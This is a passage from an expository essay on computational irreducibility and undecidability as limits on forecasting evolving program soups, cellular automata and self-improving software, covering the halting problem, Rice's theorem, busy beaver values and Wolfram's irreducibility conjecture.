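# Computational irreducibility and undecidability as limits on forecasting open-ended processes

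## The question and the terms it needs

Computational irreducibility and undecidability are ideas from the theory of computation that set limits on forecasting. A process is computationally irreducible if no shortcut can find a later state in substantially fewer steps than the process takes to reach it. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single procedure always halts with the right answer. Since the 1980s, researchers have used both ideas to argue that, because biological evolution, artificial life and self-improving software can carry out any computation, nobody can know in advance what they will produce. Some steps of that argument have been proved and others rest on conjecture, and much depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

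### A soup of programs

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their language has ten instructions and keeps code and data on the same tape, so a running program can overwrite itself. In each epoch, the simulation picks random pairs of programs, joins the two strings end to end, runs the result for a bounded number of steps and splits it in half again. The set-up doesn't reward copying or any other behaviour. Yet stable self-replicators, which are programs that write copies of themselves over the strings they are paired with, appeared within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs.

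What happens after that is harder to guess. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger soup of 32-byte programs for the Z80, an old 8-bit microprocessor. Programs interacted more often if they correctly computed a given polynomial. The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved polynomials fell. Later, a replicator that copied itself with a single block-copy instruction took over. This left most of its bytes free for arithmetic, and the number of solved polynomials rose again. When the experimenters deleted that instruction and its close relatives from the language, a third design with an explicit copying loop evolved instead, but it took far longer to do so.

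Suppose an observer has the complete code of such a soup and every byte of its starting state, and wants to know today what the soup will contain after a billion epochs (the main runs of Cicala and colleagues lasted a million). She can run the program and wait, but the question is whether she can find out any other way.

The same question applies to software that improves itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent that keeps an ever-growing archive of new agents. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to evolve programs that compete for control of a shared memory, with each new program trained against all its predecessors.

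### Rules, states and universal machines

The state of a process is everything that its next step depends on. A rule is deterministic if the same state always leads to the same next state. In the 2024 experiments, a pseudo-random number generator, which is an ordinary algorithm, chooses the soup's pairings and mutations. If the state includes the generator's internal number, the soup is deterministic even though it looks random. The same start then gives the same history byte for byte, so the observer lacks no information.

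The standard model of a deterministic computation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing defined in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At every step the machine reads the symbol in the current cell and follows a finite table of instructions to rewrite the symbol, change its internal state and move one cell left or right. It stops when it enters certain states. Definitions differ in detail, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that these differences don't change which tasks a machine can compute. For any program in an ordinary programming language, some Turing machine performs the same computation.

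A process is universal, or Turing-complete, if with a suitable starting state and unlimited memory it can carry out any computation. The program goes in through the starting state; the rule stays fixed. Very simple rules can have this property, and the best-known examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each updated at every step by one fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In the automaton called Rule 110 the grid is a single row of 0s and 1s, and a cell's new value depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour:

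| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Start with a single 1 in a row of 0s. The cell to its left sees 001 and becomes 1, the cell itself sees 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right sees 100 and stays 0. Three steps give:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
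| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |

The 0 inside the last row comes from the 111 in the row above. Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* that this rule is universal, as Stephen Wolfram had conjectured in 1985. The proof needs a specially prepared starting row with a repeating background, so it does not show that the rule computes anything interesting from a single 1. From a row of 0s, the rule produces only 0s forever, since 000 gives 0. Universality describes what a rule can do from some starting states, and its behaviour from others may be simple.

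Comparing a forecast with a simulation requires counting the steps each takes. Computer scientists count elementary operations and look at how the count grows with the size of the task, ignoring constant factors; O(n²) means "at most some constant times n²" for large n. In the example above, the pattern spreads one cell to the left per step, so step t takes t + 1 cell updates and n steps take n(n + 3)/2, a running time of O(n²). Three steps take 9 updates, and a billion take about 5 × 10¹⁷. If a clock hand with twelve positions starts at position 0, its position after n steps is the remainder when n is divided by twelve, so after a billion steps it is at position 4. This calculation is a shortcut because the work grows with the number of digits in n instead of with n.

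### What makes a process open-ended

An open-ended process keeps producing new kinds of outcome without settling into repetition. The outcomes must be new in kind because a counter that runs 1, 2, 3 and so on also never repeats, yet its state at step n is easy to predict. "New kinds" has proved awkward to define mathematically, and recent attempts differ in what they measure.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, and after seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts artifact T and incurs a loss ℓ(t,T), which is larger for worse predictions. The system is novel if for every t and every T > t there is some later T′ with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)], where E is the expected value. This means that there is always a later artifact that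 is harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far. The system is learnable if E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)] whenever t < t′ < T, so that a longer history always improves predictions on average. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing pure noise is not novel, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, nothing gets harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new distributions is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off.

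Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. Their definition concerns bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown parameters θ. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that a choice of action A must carry to reach ρ on average. Formally, it is the infimum of the mutual information I(θ;A) over all choices whose expected reward is at least ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds. A bandit with finitely many actions is not open-ended, because choosing one of k actions never takes more than log k units of information. Zhu and Van Roy also construct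 an open-ended environment, in which the agent can switch on any finite set of components from an infinite supply. Each component has its own unknown value, −1 on average, so the agent must keep discovering which ones are worth having. The definition does not yet cover environments with a changing state, such as the soup.

The observer's difficulty in predicting the soup is computational, and neither definition measures it. She knows the rule and the starting bytes, so there is no unknown θ for her to learn about. With unlimited computing time she could also predict every artifact with zero loss, and then the soup would not be novel to her in the sense of Hughes and colleagues. They make a similar point about Go, where a player who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in the successive versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. The argument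 from universality is about the observer's computational difficulty.

### The argument and its two claims

In its usual form the argument runs as follows.

1. The process is universal.
2. Universal processes are undecidable or computationally irreducible.
3. So nobody can forecast the process except by running it.

The "or" in the second line joins two claims that need separate treatment. Undecidability concerns whether something will ever happen, with no time limit. No method can answer every question of the kind "will a replicator ever appear?" for every starting state. This claim rests on Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable and on Rice's generalisation of it. Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues (2017) explain the core of the reasoning in *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics*. If a universal computer could predict whether it would halt, someone could program it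 to do the opposite of what it predicted.

Irreducibility concerns a process's state at a definite time, such as epoch one billion. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) observes that one can always calculate this state by simulating each step. A process is irreducible if no method gives the state at step n substantially sooner than simulation does. For most processes of interest, irreducibility is a conjecture associated with Wolfram.

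Neither undecidability nor computational irreducibility implies the other. A universal machine can be slowed down so that it makes its real moves only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and runs a timer in between. Whether it ever halts is still undecidable, but there is an enormous shortcut to its state at step one billion, which anyone can work out from 29 real moves and a little arithmetic for the timer. Conversely, a process with finite memory must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle one can settle any question about its eventual outcome by running it until it repeats, even though there may be no shortcut through its first billion steps.

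The soup is finite. Its 131,072 programs hold about 67 million bits, so they have about 2 to the power of 67 million possible arrangements, a number with some 20 million digits. Strictly speaking, the first premise is therefore false of the soup, as it is of every physical computer. *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports researchers' view that only idealised systems with something infinite in them can be truly undecidable. Some conclude that the undecidability results have little practical significance. Others reply that science depends on infinite idealisations anyway; oceanographers, for example, treat water as a continuous fluid. The soup's finite size is little help to an observer, since it might not repeat for a number of epochs with millions of digits. But because real systems are finite, the case for limits on forecasting them has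 to rest mostly on the claim about speed.

Even with unlimited memory, the first premise would need a separate argument, because a universal programming language does not make a soup of programs universal. The argument would have to show that, despite random pairings and bounded runs, there is still a starting soup for every computation. The premises are also not about open-endedness, and a universal rule can have a run in which nothing new ever happens, as Rule 110 does on a row of 0s. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, take a more direct route. They define a strong form of open-ended evolution and prove that any system showing it must be undecidable.

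The third line also claims more than the first two can support. In the soups of Cicala and colleagues, wasteful replicators came first and compact ones reliably took over later, in averages over 100 random starts. An observer who had seen some of those runs could forecast that order for the next one without running it or knowing which bytes it would produce. Kumar and colleagues likewise find that independent runs produce programs whose behaviour converges. Forecasts like these answer one coarse question about typical runs. A forecaster may not need a method that answers every question, which undecidability rules out, or a quick way to find the exact state, which irreducibility rules out.

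### How this differs from chaos

Chaos, the more familiar obstacle to forecasting, works differently. One example is a process that starts with a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, multiplies it by ten and drops the whole-number part, so 0.31415… becomes 0.1415…, then 0.415…. Each step moves the unknown digits one place closer to the decimal point, so someone who knows only the first six decimal places of the starting number knows nothing about the value after six steps, however fast her computer is. Prokopenko and colleagues quote the physicist Charles Bennett as saying that a chaotic system "exponentially amplifies ignorance of its initial condition".

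If she knows all the digits, though, she can find the state after a billion steps by dropping the first billion digits and reading off the rest. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, uses a binary version of this example to argue that such a system is chaotic but not complex, because one can jump ahead. Moore then changes the rule so that it reads a few digits near the point, rewrites them, and shifts left or right depending on what it read. Rules of this type can imitate any Turing machine, and Moore shows how to realise them with a single particle bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors. Whether the particle ever enters a given region is then undecidable, even for someone who knows its starting position exactly. In the example Moore simulates, neighbouring paths separate more slowly than exponentially, so by the usual measure the motion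 is less unstable than ordinary chaos.

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the present perfectly and computes the whole future from it. Chaos would not limit this intelligence, but undecidability would, at least in a world with infinite memory or infinitely precise positions. If a process were irreducible, the intelligence would get its answer no sooner than anyone else running the process at the same speed. The observer of the soup is in the same position on a small scale. She has every byte, so better measurement would not help her.

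Evidence about whether an open-ended process can be forecast comes from proofs and computer experiments. Only a proof can rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of. But a proof applies to an idealised system with exactly stated properties, which a given soup or piece of software may not have. Experiments deal with finite systems directly. If an experimenter finds a working shortcut, the process is not irreducible. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence of irreducibility, because the search may have missed it.

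## Undecidability proofs: the halting problem and Rice's theorem

### Why no program decides halting

The proofs that rule out every forecasting method at once go back to Turing (1936). *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* calls a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal digits, and then defines a number that no machine can write down. The Entscheidungsproblem is David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure can tell which statements of formal logic are provable, and Turing showed that none can. Turing's machines are meant to print digits forever, so Turing asked which machines keep printing. Later authors asked instead whether a program ever stops. This is the halting problem, and its undecidability has a short proof.

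A program is a finite string of symbols, so one program can take the text of another as its input. Suppose a program H takes any program p and input x, always halts, and returns "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs forever.

1. Write a new program D, which takes a program text p and runs H on the pair (p, p). This checks whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H returns "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "no", D halts.
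3. Give D its own text as input. If H returns "yes" for (D, D), then D loops, so "yes" was wrong. If H returns "no", then D halts, so "no" was wrong.

H must return one of the two answers and both are wrong, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each program and a column for each program text, D does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal.

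Prokopenko and colleagues trace undecidability in Turing machines, cellular automata and formal logic to the same three ingredients. Programs can serve as data, which lets D receive its own text. The system can express negation, which lets D do the opposite of what H returns. The system also has potential access to unlimited memory. The proof fails if memory is limited, because a checker can run a program with finite memory until it halts or repeats a state. This checker needs more memory than the programs it checks, so a program D that contained it would be too large for it to check.

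Giving the program no input doesn't make the problem easier. For any program p and input x, one can write a program that starts from a blank tape, writes x on it and then runs p. A method that decided halting from a blank tape would therefore decide it for every input. From here on, "M halts" means that machine M halts when started on a blank tape.

Halting is still semi-decidable, because if M halts, running it will eventually confirm this. No procedure can confirm every case in which a machine runs forever. If one could, running it alongside M would decide halting, because one of the two would eventually finish.

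### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that almost every question about what a program computes is undecidable, as the halting problem is. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the theorem in terms of functions. Every program computes a function that is defined on exactly the inputs on which the program halts. A set P of such functions is non-trivial if it contains some but not all of them. Rice's theorem is that for every non-trivial P, no program can decide which programs compute a function in P.

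The proof turns any decider for P into a decider for halting. Consider the empty function, which has no value for any input and which any program that always loops computes. Assume that it is not in P. (If it is, use the set of all functions outside P instead, since a decider for one set is also a decider for the other.) Because P is non-trivial, some program g computes a function in P. Now take any machine M and write a program Q that does the following with an input x:

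1. Set x aside and run M from a blank tape.
2. If M halts, run g on x and return the result.

If M halts, Q returns what g returns, so its function is in P. If M runs forever, Q never reaches the second step, so it computes the empty function, which is not in P. A decider for P could therefore determine from the text of Q whether M halts, which is impossible. Writing Q only requires joining two program texts, not running M. Turning one problem into another this way is called a reduction, and nearly all later undecidability proofs use one.

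The theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend on nothing but the function. If two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. Gumbau Mezquita gives the number of states in a machine's description as an example of a structural property, which anyone can check by counting. Some other cases are less obvious:

| Question about a program | Does Rice's theorem apply? | Can one method decide it for all programs? |
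|---|---|---|
| Does it halt on every input? | Yes | No |
| Does it ever return 0? | Yes | No |
| Does it compute the same function as a given sorting program? | Yes | No |
| Does it compute a computable function? | No, trivial | Yes, the answer is always "yes" |
| Does it have at most 100 states? | No, structural | Yes, by counting |
| Does it halt on input 0 within 1,000 steps? | No, depends on speed | Yes, by running it |
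| Does it print its own text? | No, depends on the text | No, by a separate proof |

The last row matters for the soups of programs, where the main event is the arrival of a replicator. Suppose one program prints its own text, and a second program prints the text of the first. They compute the same function but only the first copies itself, so self-copying is not a semantic property. It is still undecidable. Stephen Kleene proved that programs can obtain their own text, so one can write a program that first runs M and then prints itself. This program copies itself if and only if M halts.

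Some questions about what happens during a run are decidable and others are not. For a machine started on a blank tape, whether it ever writes a 1 is undecidable, but whether it ever moves left is easy to decide. As long as the machine moves only right, it reads only blanks, so its next internal state depends only on its current one. A machine with n internal states must therefore return to an earlier one within n steps, and if it hasn't moved left by then, it never will. Whether a trait ever appears in an evolving population is also a question about what happens during a run, so proving it undecidable requires its own reduction.

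### Will this trait ever appear?

Take a simulated population of organisms that reproduce, mutate and compete, and suppose that each has a gene for its colour. The question is whether a blue organism will ever appear. For any machine M, one can change the simulation like this:

1. Set aside part of the memory for M and its tape, and keep the organisms out of it.
2. Start without blue organisms, and change the mutation rule so that it never produces blue.
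3. In every epoch, update the organisms as before and then carry out one step of M.
4. When M halts, turn one organism blue.

Suppose that for any program M, we can build a simulation in which a blue organism appears if and only if M halts. A program that could determine from the rules and starting state of any such simulation whether a blue organism ever appears would decide the halting problem, so no such program exists.

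The question is semi-decidable, because an observer who runs the simulation will eventually see the blue organism if it ever appears. But no program can calculate in general, from the rules and the starting state, an epoch by which blue must appear if it is ever going to. If one could, running the simulation up to that epoch would settle the question, and this would again decide halting. An observer can't confirm by watching that a trait will never appear, and no other procedure can confirm it in every case where it is true.

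This construction seems contrived because the blue organism has nothing to do with evolution, and changing M changes the rules. Placing a universal machine in the reserved memory, with the description of M on its tape, keeps the rules the same for every M. The question is then undecidable across the starting states of one simulation. To answer the objection about evolution, one would have to build the machine out of the organisms themselves, which is possible in principle if the population is universal.

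A proof that the arrival of a particular trait is undecidable in a given system must show, in addition to universality, that the machine's halting can cause the trait and that nothing else can cause it first. If blue organisms appear by epoch ten from every starting state, for example, the question of whether they will appear is decidable, because the answer is always "yes" however much the population can compute.

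### A particle with an exactly known start

The same reduction works for some physical systems, at least in theory. In Moore's system of a particle and curved mirrors, the digits of one coordinate represent the tape on one side of the simulated machine's head, and the digits of the other coordinate represent the tape on the other side. The machine halts when the particle enters a certain region of space, so that region has the same role as the blue organism. Moore concludes more broadly of such systems, in a passage that Prokopenko and colleagues quote, that "virtually any question about their long-term dynamics is undecidable".

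A formula for ordinary chaos makes the contrast plain. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the time for which a forecast of a chaotic system stays useful as

T(ε) = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)).

Here ε is the error in the measured starting point, δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, λ is the rate at which neighbouring paths separate and C is a constant. For the multiply-by-ten rule, λ is the natural logarithm of 10, so each extra decimal place in the measurement extends the forecast by one step. As ε shrinks to zero, T grows without limit. Forecasts of Moore's particle, however, remain limited even when ε is zero.

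The result depends on infinitely precise positions, though. If the imitated machine uses 100 binary cells on one side of its head, the matching coordinate has to be accurate to about one part in 10³⁰. In an apparatus one metre wide, that is a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Moore's proof therefore shows that the laws of motion don't by themselves exclude undecidability, but not that any real particle has an undecidable future.

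### No general method, and no answer in this case

The theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but they don't identify any particular program whose behaviour nobody can predict. Undecidability always concerns an infinite class of questions. If the question is only whether one particular machine halts, either a short program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer, though nobody may know which.

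The halting proof shows that every reliable method misses some case, but it doesn't produce a case that all methods miss. Suppose now that H is reliable in the sense that it never gives a wrong answer, though it sometimes runs forever without giving one. D is built from H as before. Either answer about the pair (D, D) would be wrong, so H runs forever on it. D, run on its own code, can't halt until H answers, so it never halts. Anyone who knows that H is reliable can therefore work out that D doesn't halt and add that answer to H as a special case. The improved program misses a different case, which someone can find in the same way.

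Gumbau Mezquita's paper infers from Rice's theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property "of a Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable, where an alignment property is a set of functions that counts as safe behaviour. This holds for a verifier that must handle any program, which is easy to confuse with checking one particular system. A developer checking one system has only a single case to decide, and can design the system to be easy to check. The paper accepts that one can verify a fixed finite system at a given moment, and it bases much of its argument on programs that rewrite themselves.

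### The busy beaver function

A problem that Tibor Radó posed in 1962 is a good test of how far people can get by taking cases of the halting problem one at a time. He asked for the largest number of steps, S(n), that a Turing machine with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 can run from a tape of 0s before it halts, excluding machines that never halt. S(n) is also often written BB(n). Its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

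S(n) is the deadline that the observer of the blue organisms lacked. If M has n states and hasn't halted after S(n) steps, it never will. A program that computed S(n) for every n could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, so S is not computable. A computable upper bound on S would also work as a deadline, so no such bound exists either.

S eventually exceeds every computable function f. For any such f, a machine with some fixed number of states c can read a number n from its tape, compute f(n) and then run for more than f(n) further steps before it halts. Writing n on the blank tape first takes about log₂ n more states, one for each binary digit. The combined machine has about c + log₂ n states and runs for more than f(n) steps. For all large enough n, c + log₂ n is less than n, and since extra states never lower the maximum number of steps, S(n) is greater than f(n).

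S(n) can still be found for particular values of n. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless", but twenty years later Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) = 47,176,870. The result was verified with Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

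There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the instruction table of a five-state machine. Many of these differ only in the names of the states or in instructions that the machine never reaches, which left 181,385,789 machines to examine. The ones that halt were easy, since a modern computer can run 47 million steps quickly. For the others, the contributors wrote "deciders", programs that determine whether machines in a large family halt and leave the rest undecided. Most deciders look for a set of configurations (tape, head position and internal state) that includes the starting configuration, includes no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set can never halt, so there is no need to follow its run.

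Thirteen machines remained, and each needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop, which is too many steps for any computer to simulate one by one. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

### Six states and beyond

With more states, a machine can encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe one with 25 states that checks the even numbers in turn and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. A machine with 748 states searches through all the proofs in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF can't prove that it does, so ZF can't establish the value of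 S(748). BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), says that in September 2026 a pseudonymous user working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported a machine of this kind with only 256 states, and that a formal check was in progress. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that ZF can't establish even the value of S(20).

The 748-state machine is the closest the theory comes to a single case without an answer, and this limit depends on the choice of axioms. If we add the axiom that ZF is consistent, we can immediately prove that the machine never halts. But there is then some other machine for which the larger system can't prove whether it halts.

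The value of S(6) is still unknown. In May 2023 the list of undecided six-state machines had 1,458,704 entries, according to BusyBeaverWiki. By 30 October 2026 it had 1,303, or 608 counting equivalent machines once (BusyBeaverWiki, *BB(6)*). AI systems have done a growing share of this work. They were a large factor in September 2026, when the count that treats equivalent machines as one fell from 964 to 797 in about three weeks. Every machine still on the list has run for at least 10¹³ steps without halting.

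A long run without halting is no evidence that a machine will never halt. The current record holder, which a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in ordinary notation. Researchers know that machines like this halt because their simulators prove rules that skip huge stretches of the run.

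Some of the remaining machines look much harder than the rest. The best known is Antihydra, whose behaviour follows a simple arithmetic rule. Starting from 8, each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd x by (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even numbers have appeared. Nobody has proved that this never happens, and the problem resembles the notoriously difficult Collatz conjecture, which concerns a similar rule.

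Yet forecasting Antihydra is easy. If each number is equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, then twice the number of evens minus the number of odds grows by half a unit per step on average. The chance that this difference ever falls one unit below its current value is about 0.618, and the chance that it ever falls k units below is 0.618 to the power of k. In simulations the difference has already passed a billion. Blanchard and colleagues put the probability that Antihydra ever halts at about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵. They also warn that such arguments can fail, because poor probabilistic models have given a halting probability of 1 for a machine that provably never halts. Another six-state machine is harder to forecast, with an estimated 2/5 chance of halting.

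Knowing exactly how a machine behaves may also leave open whether it halts. In October 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge presented a system, built on the language model Gemini, that looks for patterns in simulated runs, conjectures rules that cover many steps at once and then proves them. The system can revise its rules while it searches for a proof in the proof assistant Lean, but it can't change the machine's definition or starting configuration (*At the Limits of Computability*, 2026). Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* that the system found and proved exact rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis. The rules let a simulator skip ahead, but nobody knows whether any of the 11 machines halts.

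## Computational irreducibility: Wolfram's conjecture and attempts to define it

### Wolfram's argument from universality

Wolfram's conjecture concerns how quickly a forecaster can find a process's state at a fixed date, which the halting proofs don't settle. According to Wolfram Science's *History of computational irreducibility*, Wolfram was struck in the early 1980s by how hard it was to find formulas for the behaviour of cellular automata, and by 1984 he had made computational irreducibility an explicit concept. Scientists already knew of systems without convenient formulas, such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity, but they mostly blamed their models or expected someone cleverer to find the formula.

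Wolfram's 1985 paper argues that a forecaster can take a shortcut if her computations are more sophisticated than those the system performs. Wolfram reasons that if the system is a universal computer, no computations are more sophisticated, so she can only follow it step by step.

This doesn't follow from universality alone, because a computer can often reach the same result in several ways, some much faster than others. To multiply seven by a billion, for example, it can add seven a billion times or do one multiplication. One run of a universal machine can thus reach a result in fewer steps than another run of the same machine. The time hierarchy theorem of complexity theory does imply that no method greatly speeds up an efficient universal machine on all its programs, but it doesn't show whether a given starting state has a shortcut. Wolfram concludes more modestly in Wolfram Science, the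 online edition of his later book, that universality makes simulation unavoidable "at least in some situations".

Wolfram's broader conjecture is that irreducibility is common, even among systems that are not universal. In the 1985 paper he admits that the known ways of building universal computers out of physical systems are "arcane", and that irreducibility would be rare if it occurred only in such constructions. His examples include pictures of seven cellular automata, and he calls the last four "probably" irreducible.

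### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram generalized the conjecture into the Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication. It implies that no process in the universe can carry out computations more sophisticated than those of a universal system, and that almost every process that doesn't look simple reaches this limit. If so, a forecaster's brain or computer is no more sophisticated than most of what she would like to forecast, and irreducibility should be common.

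Wolfram's main evidence is that he found universality in practically every kind of system he considered. When he went through the possible rules of one type of system after another, many produced repetition or nested patterns, but many others behaved in far more complex ways. He expects the vast majority of these complex rules to be universal. The proof for Rule 110 also covers every larger rule that contains it. In 2007 Alex Smith won a prize from Wolfram for proving that a small Turing machine is universal, and Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, counts this as strong further evidence.

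However, of the 256 elementary rules, which have the same form as Rule 110, only Rule 110 and three simple transformations of it had been proved universal when Wolfram wrote in 2019. Wolfram also concedes that universality in a wide range of systems would not establish the full principle. Universality concerns only what a rule can do from suitable starting states, whereas the principle also covers what it does from a simple start such as a single black cell.

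Complicated behaviour is not a reliable sign of irreducibility either. One of Wolfram's examples from 2019 is a cellular automaton that generates the powers of 3 in base 6, starting 1, 3, 13, 43, 213, 1043. Each new digit is half the old digit to its right, rounded down, plus 3 if the cell's own old digit is odd. The pattern looks complex, but there is a shortcut, because squaring 3ⁿ gives 3²ⁿ. Reaching the millionth power takes 19 squarings and 6 multiplications by 3 instead of a million steps. Multiplying such long numbers is a lot of work, but with fast methods the total grows only a little faster than n, while running the automaton takes on the order of n² cell updates.

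Wolfram knew of such exceptions. In Wolfram Science he describes one class of systems that are reducible even though they don't look simple, and he suspects that such systems are very rare. Nobody can measure how rare they are, since a rule that appears irreducible may have an undiscovered shortcut.

### Why the plain definition fails

By the plain definition, a process is irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all n steps. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, object that this is too strict, because a program can go through slightly different states and still be no faster. For example, a program could simulate a cellular automaton with black and white swapped in every row, then swap them back at the end. The automaton would count as reducible because the program never goes through its actual intermediate rows,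 even though the program is no faster than a direct simulation.

A definition based only on speed also has problems, because the fastest program for any fixed output just prints it. For example, a program that stores row one billion of an automaton can print that row faster than any simulation can compute it, though nobody could write the program without already knowing the row. The definition therefore has to be about a single program that takes any n and returns the state at step n.

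The number of steps a computation needs also depends on the type of computer. To check whether a string of length l is a palindrome, a Turing machine with one tape needs about l² steps, and a machine with two tapes needs about l. For any problem, a one-tape machine needs at most about the square of the time that a machine with more tapes takes. Giving a machine more symbols and states can also cut its running time by almost any constant factor. A useful definition therefore has to fix the type of machine and ignore constant factors.

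Zwirn and Delahaye also considered defining irreducibility in terms of the states themselves. One attempt used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, and required the complexity of row n to keep up with that of the number n. An automaton that adds a black cell to each end of a black bar passes this test, even though its rows are easy to predict. Another attempt used Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. This definition fails for processes whose state is a single 0 or 1, because neither is deep, however hard it is to work out which comes next. The shortest program may also be different for every row, whereas a forecaster needs one method for all of them.

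### Irreducible functions

In their own definition, Zwirn and Delahaye represent a process as a function f on the natural numbers, where f(n) encodes the state after n steps. They build the definition as follows.

1. An enumerating Turing machine, or E-Turing machine, takes any n and computes f(n). On the way it writes f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1), in order. A plain simulation does this.
2. An enumerating machine is efficient if no other enumerating machine for f is faster by more than a constant factor. Call its running time T(n).
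3. A machine M is an approximation of an enumerating machine if, on its way to the answer, it writes data r₁, r₂ and so on in order, and one fixed program P can turn each rᵢ into f(i) quickly. "Quickly" means in F(i) steps, where F(n) becomes negligible compared with T(n)/n as n grows.
4. The function f is irreducible if every machine that computes it is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

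T(n)/n is the average time that the efficient machine spends on each value, so P can make only small corrections.

Their theorem is that no machine can compute an irreducible function faster than an efficient enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. The proof starts with any machine M that computes f. Because f is irreducible, M writes the data r₁, r₂ and so on as it runs. A second machine runs M, pauses whenever a new rᵢ appears, uses P to write out f(i), and then resumes M. Each of the roughly n pauses takes much less than T(n)/n steps, so together they take much less than T(n). But the second machine is an enumerating machine, so it needs at least about T(n) steps in all. Since the pauses account for almost none of these, M itself must take at least about T(n) steps.

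The definition requires every program that computes f, including those nobody has written, to produce something close to every earlier value along the way. The theorem uses this requirement to draw a conclusion about how fast f can be computed, but it doesn't help show that a particular process meets the requirement.

Taken literally, the definition is also very demanding for processes with long states. Row n of a cellular automaton that starts from one cell can have 2n + 1 cells, and an efficient simulation uses a number of steps proportional to n on that row. P can therefore change only a small part of the row in the time allowed, so it can't swap black and white throughout. The colour-swapping program would then seem not to count as an approximation, and its existence would make the automaton reducible, which Zwirn and Delahaye wanted to avoid. P is less restricted when f(n) is short,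 such as the colour of a single cell.

### The search for a proved example

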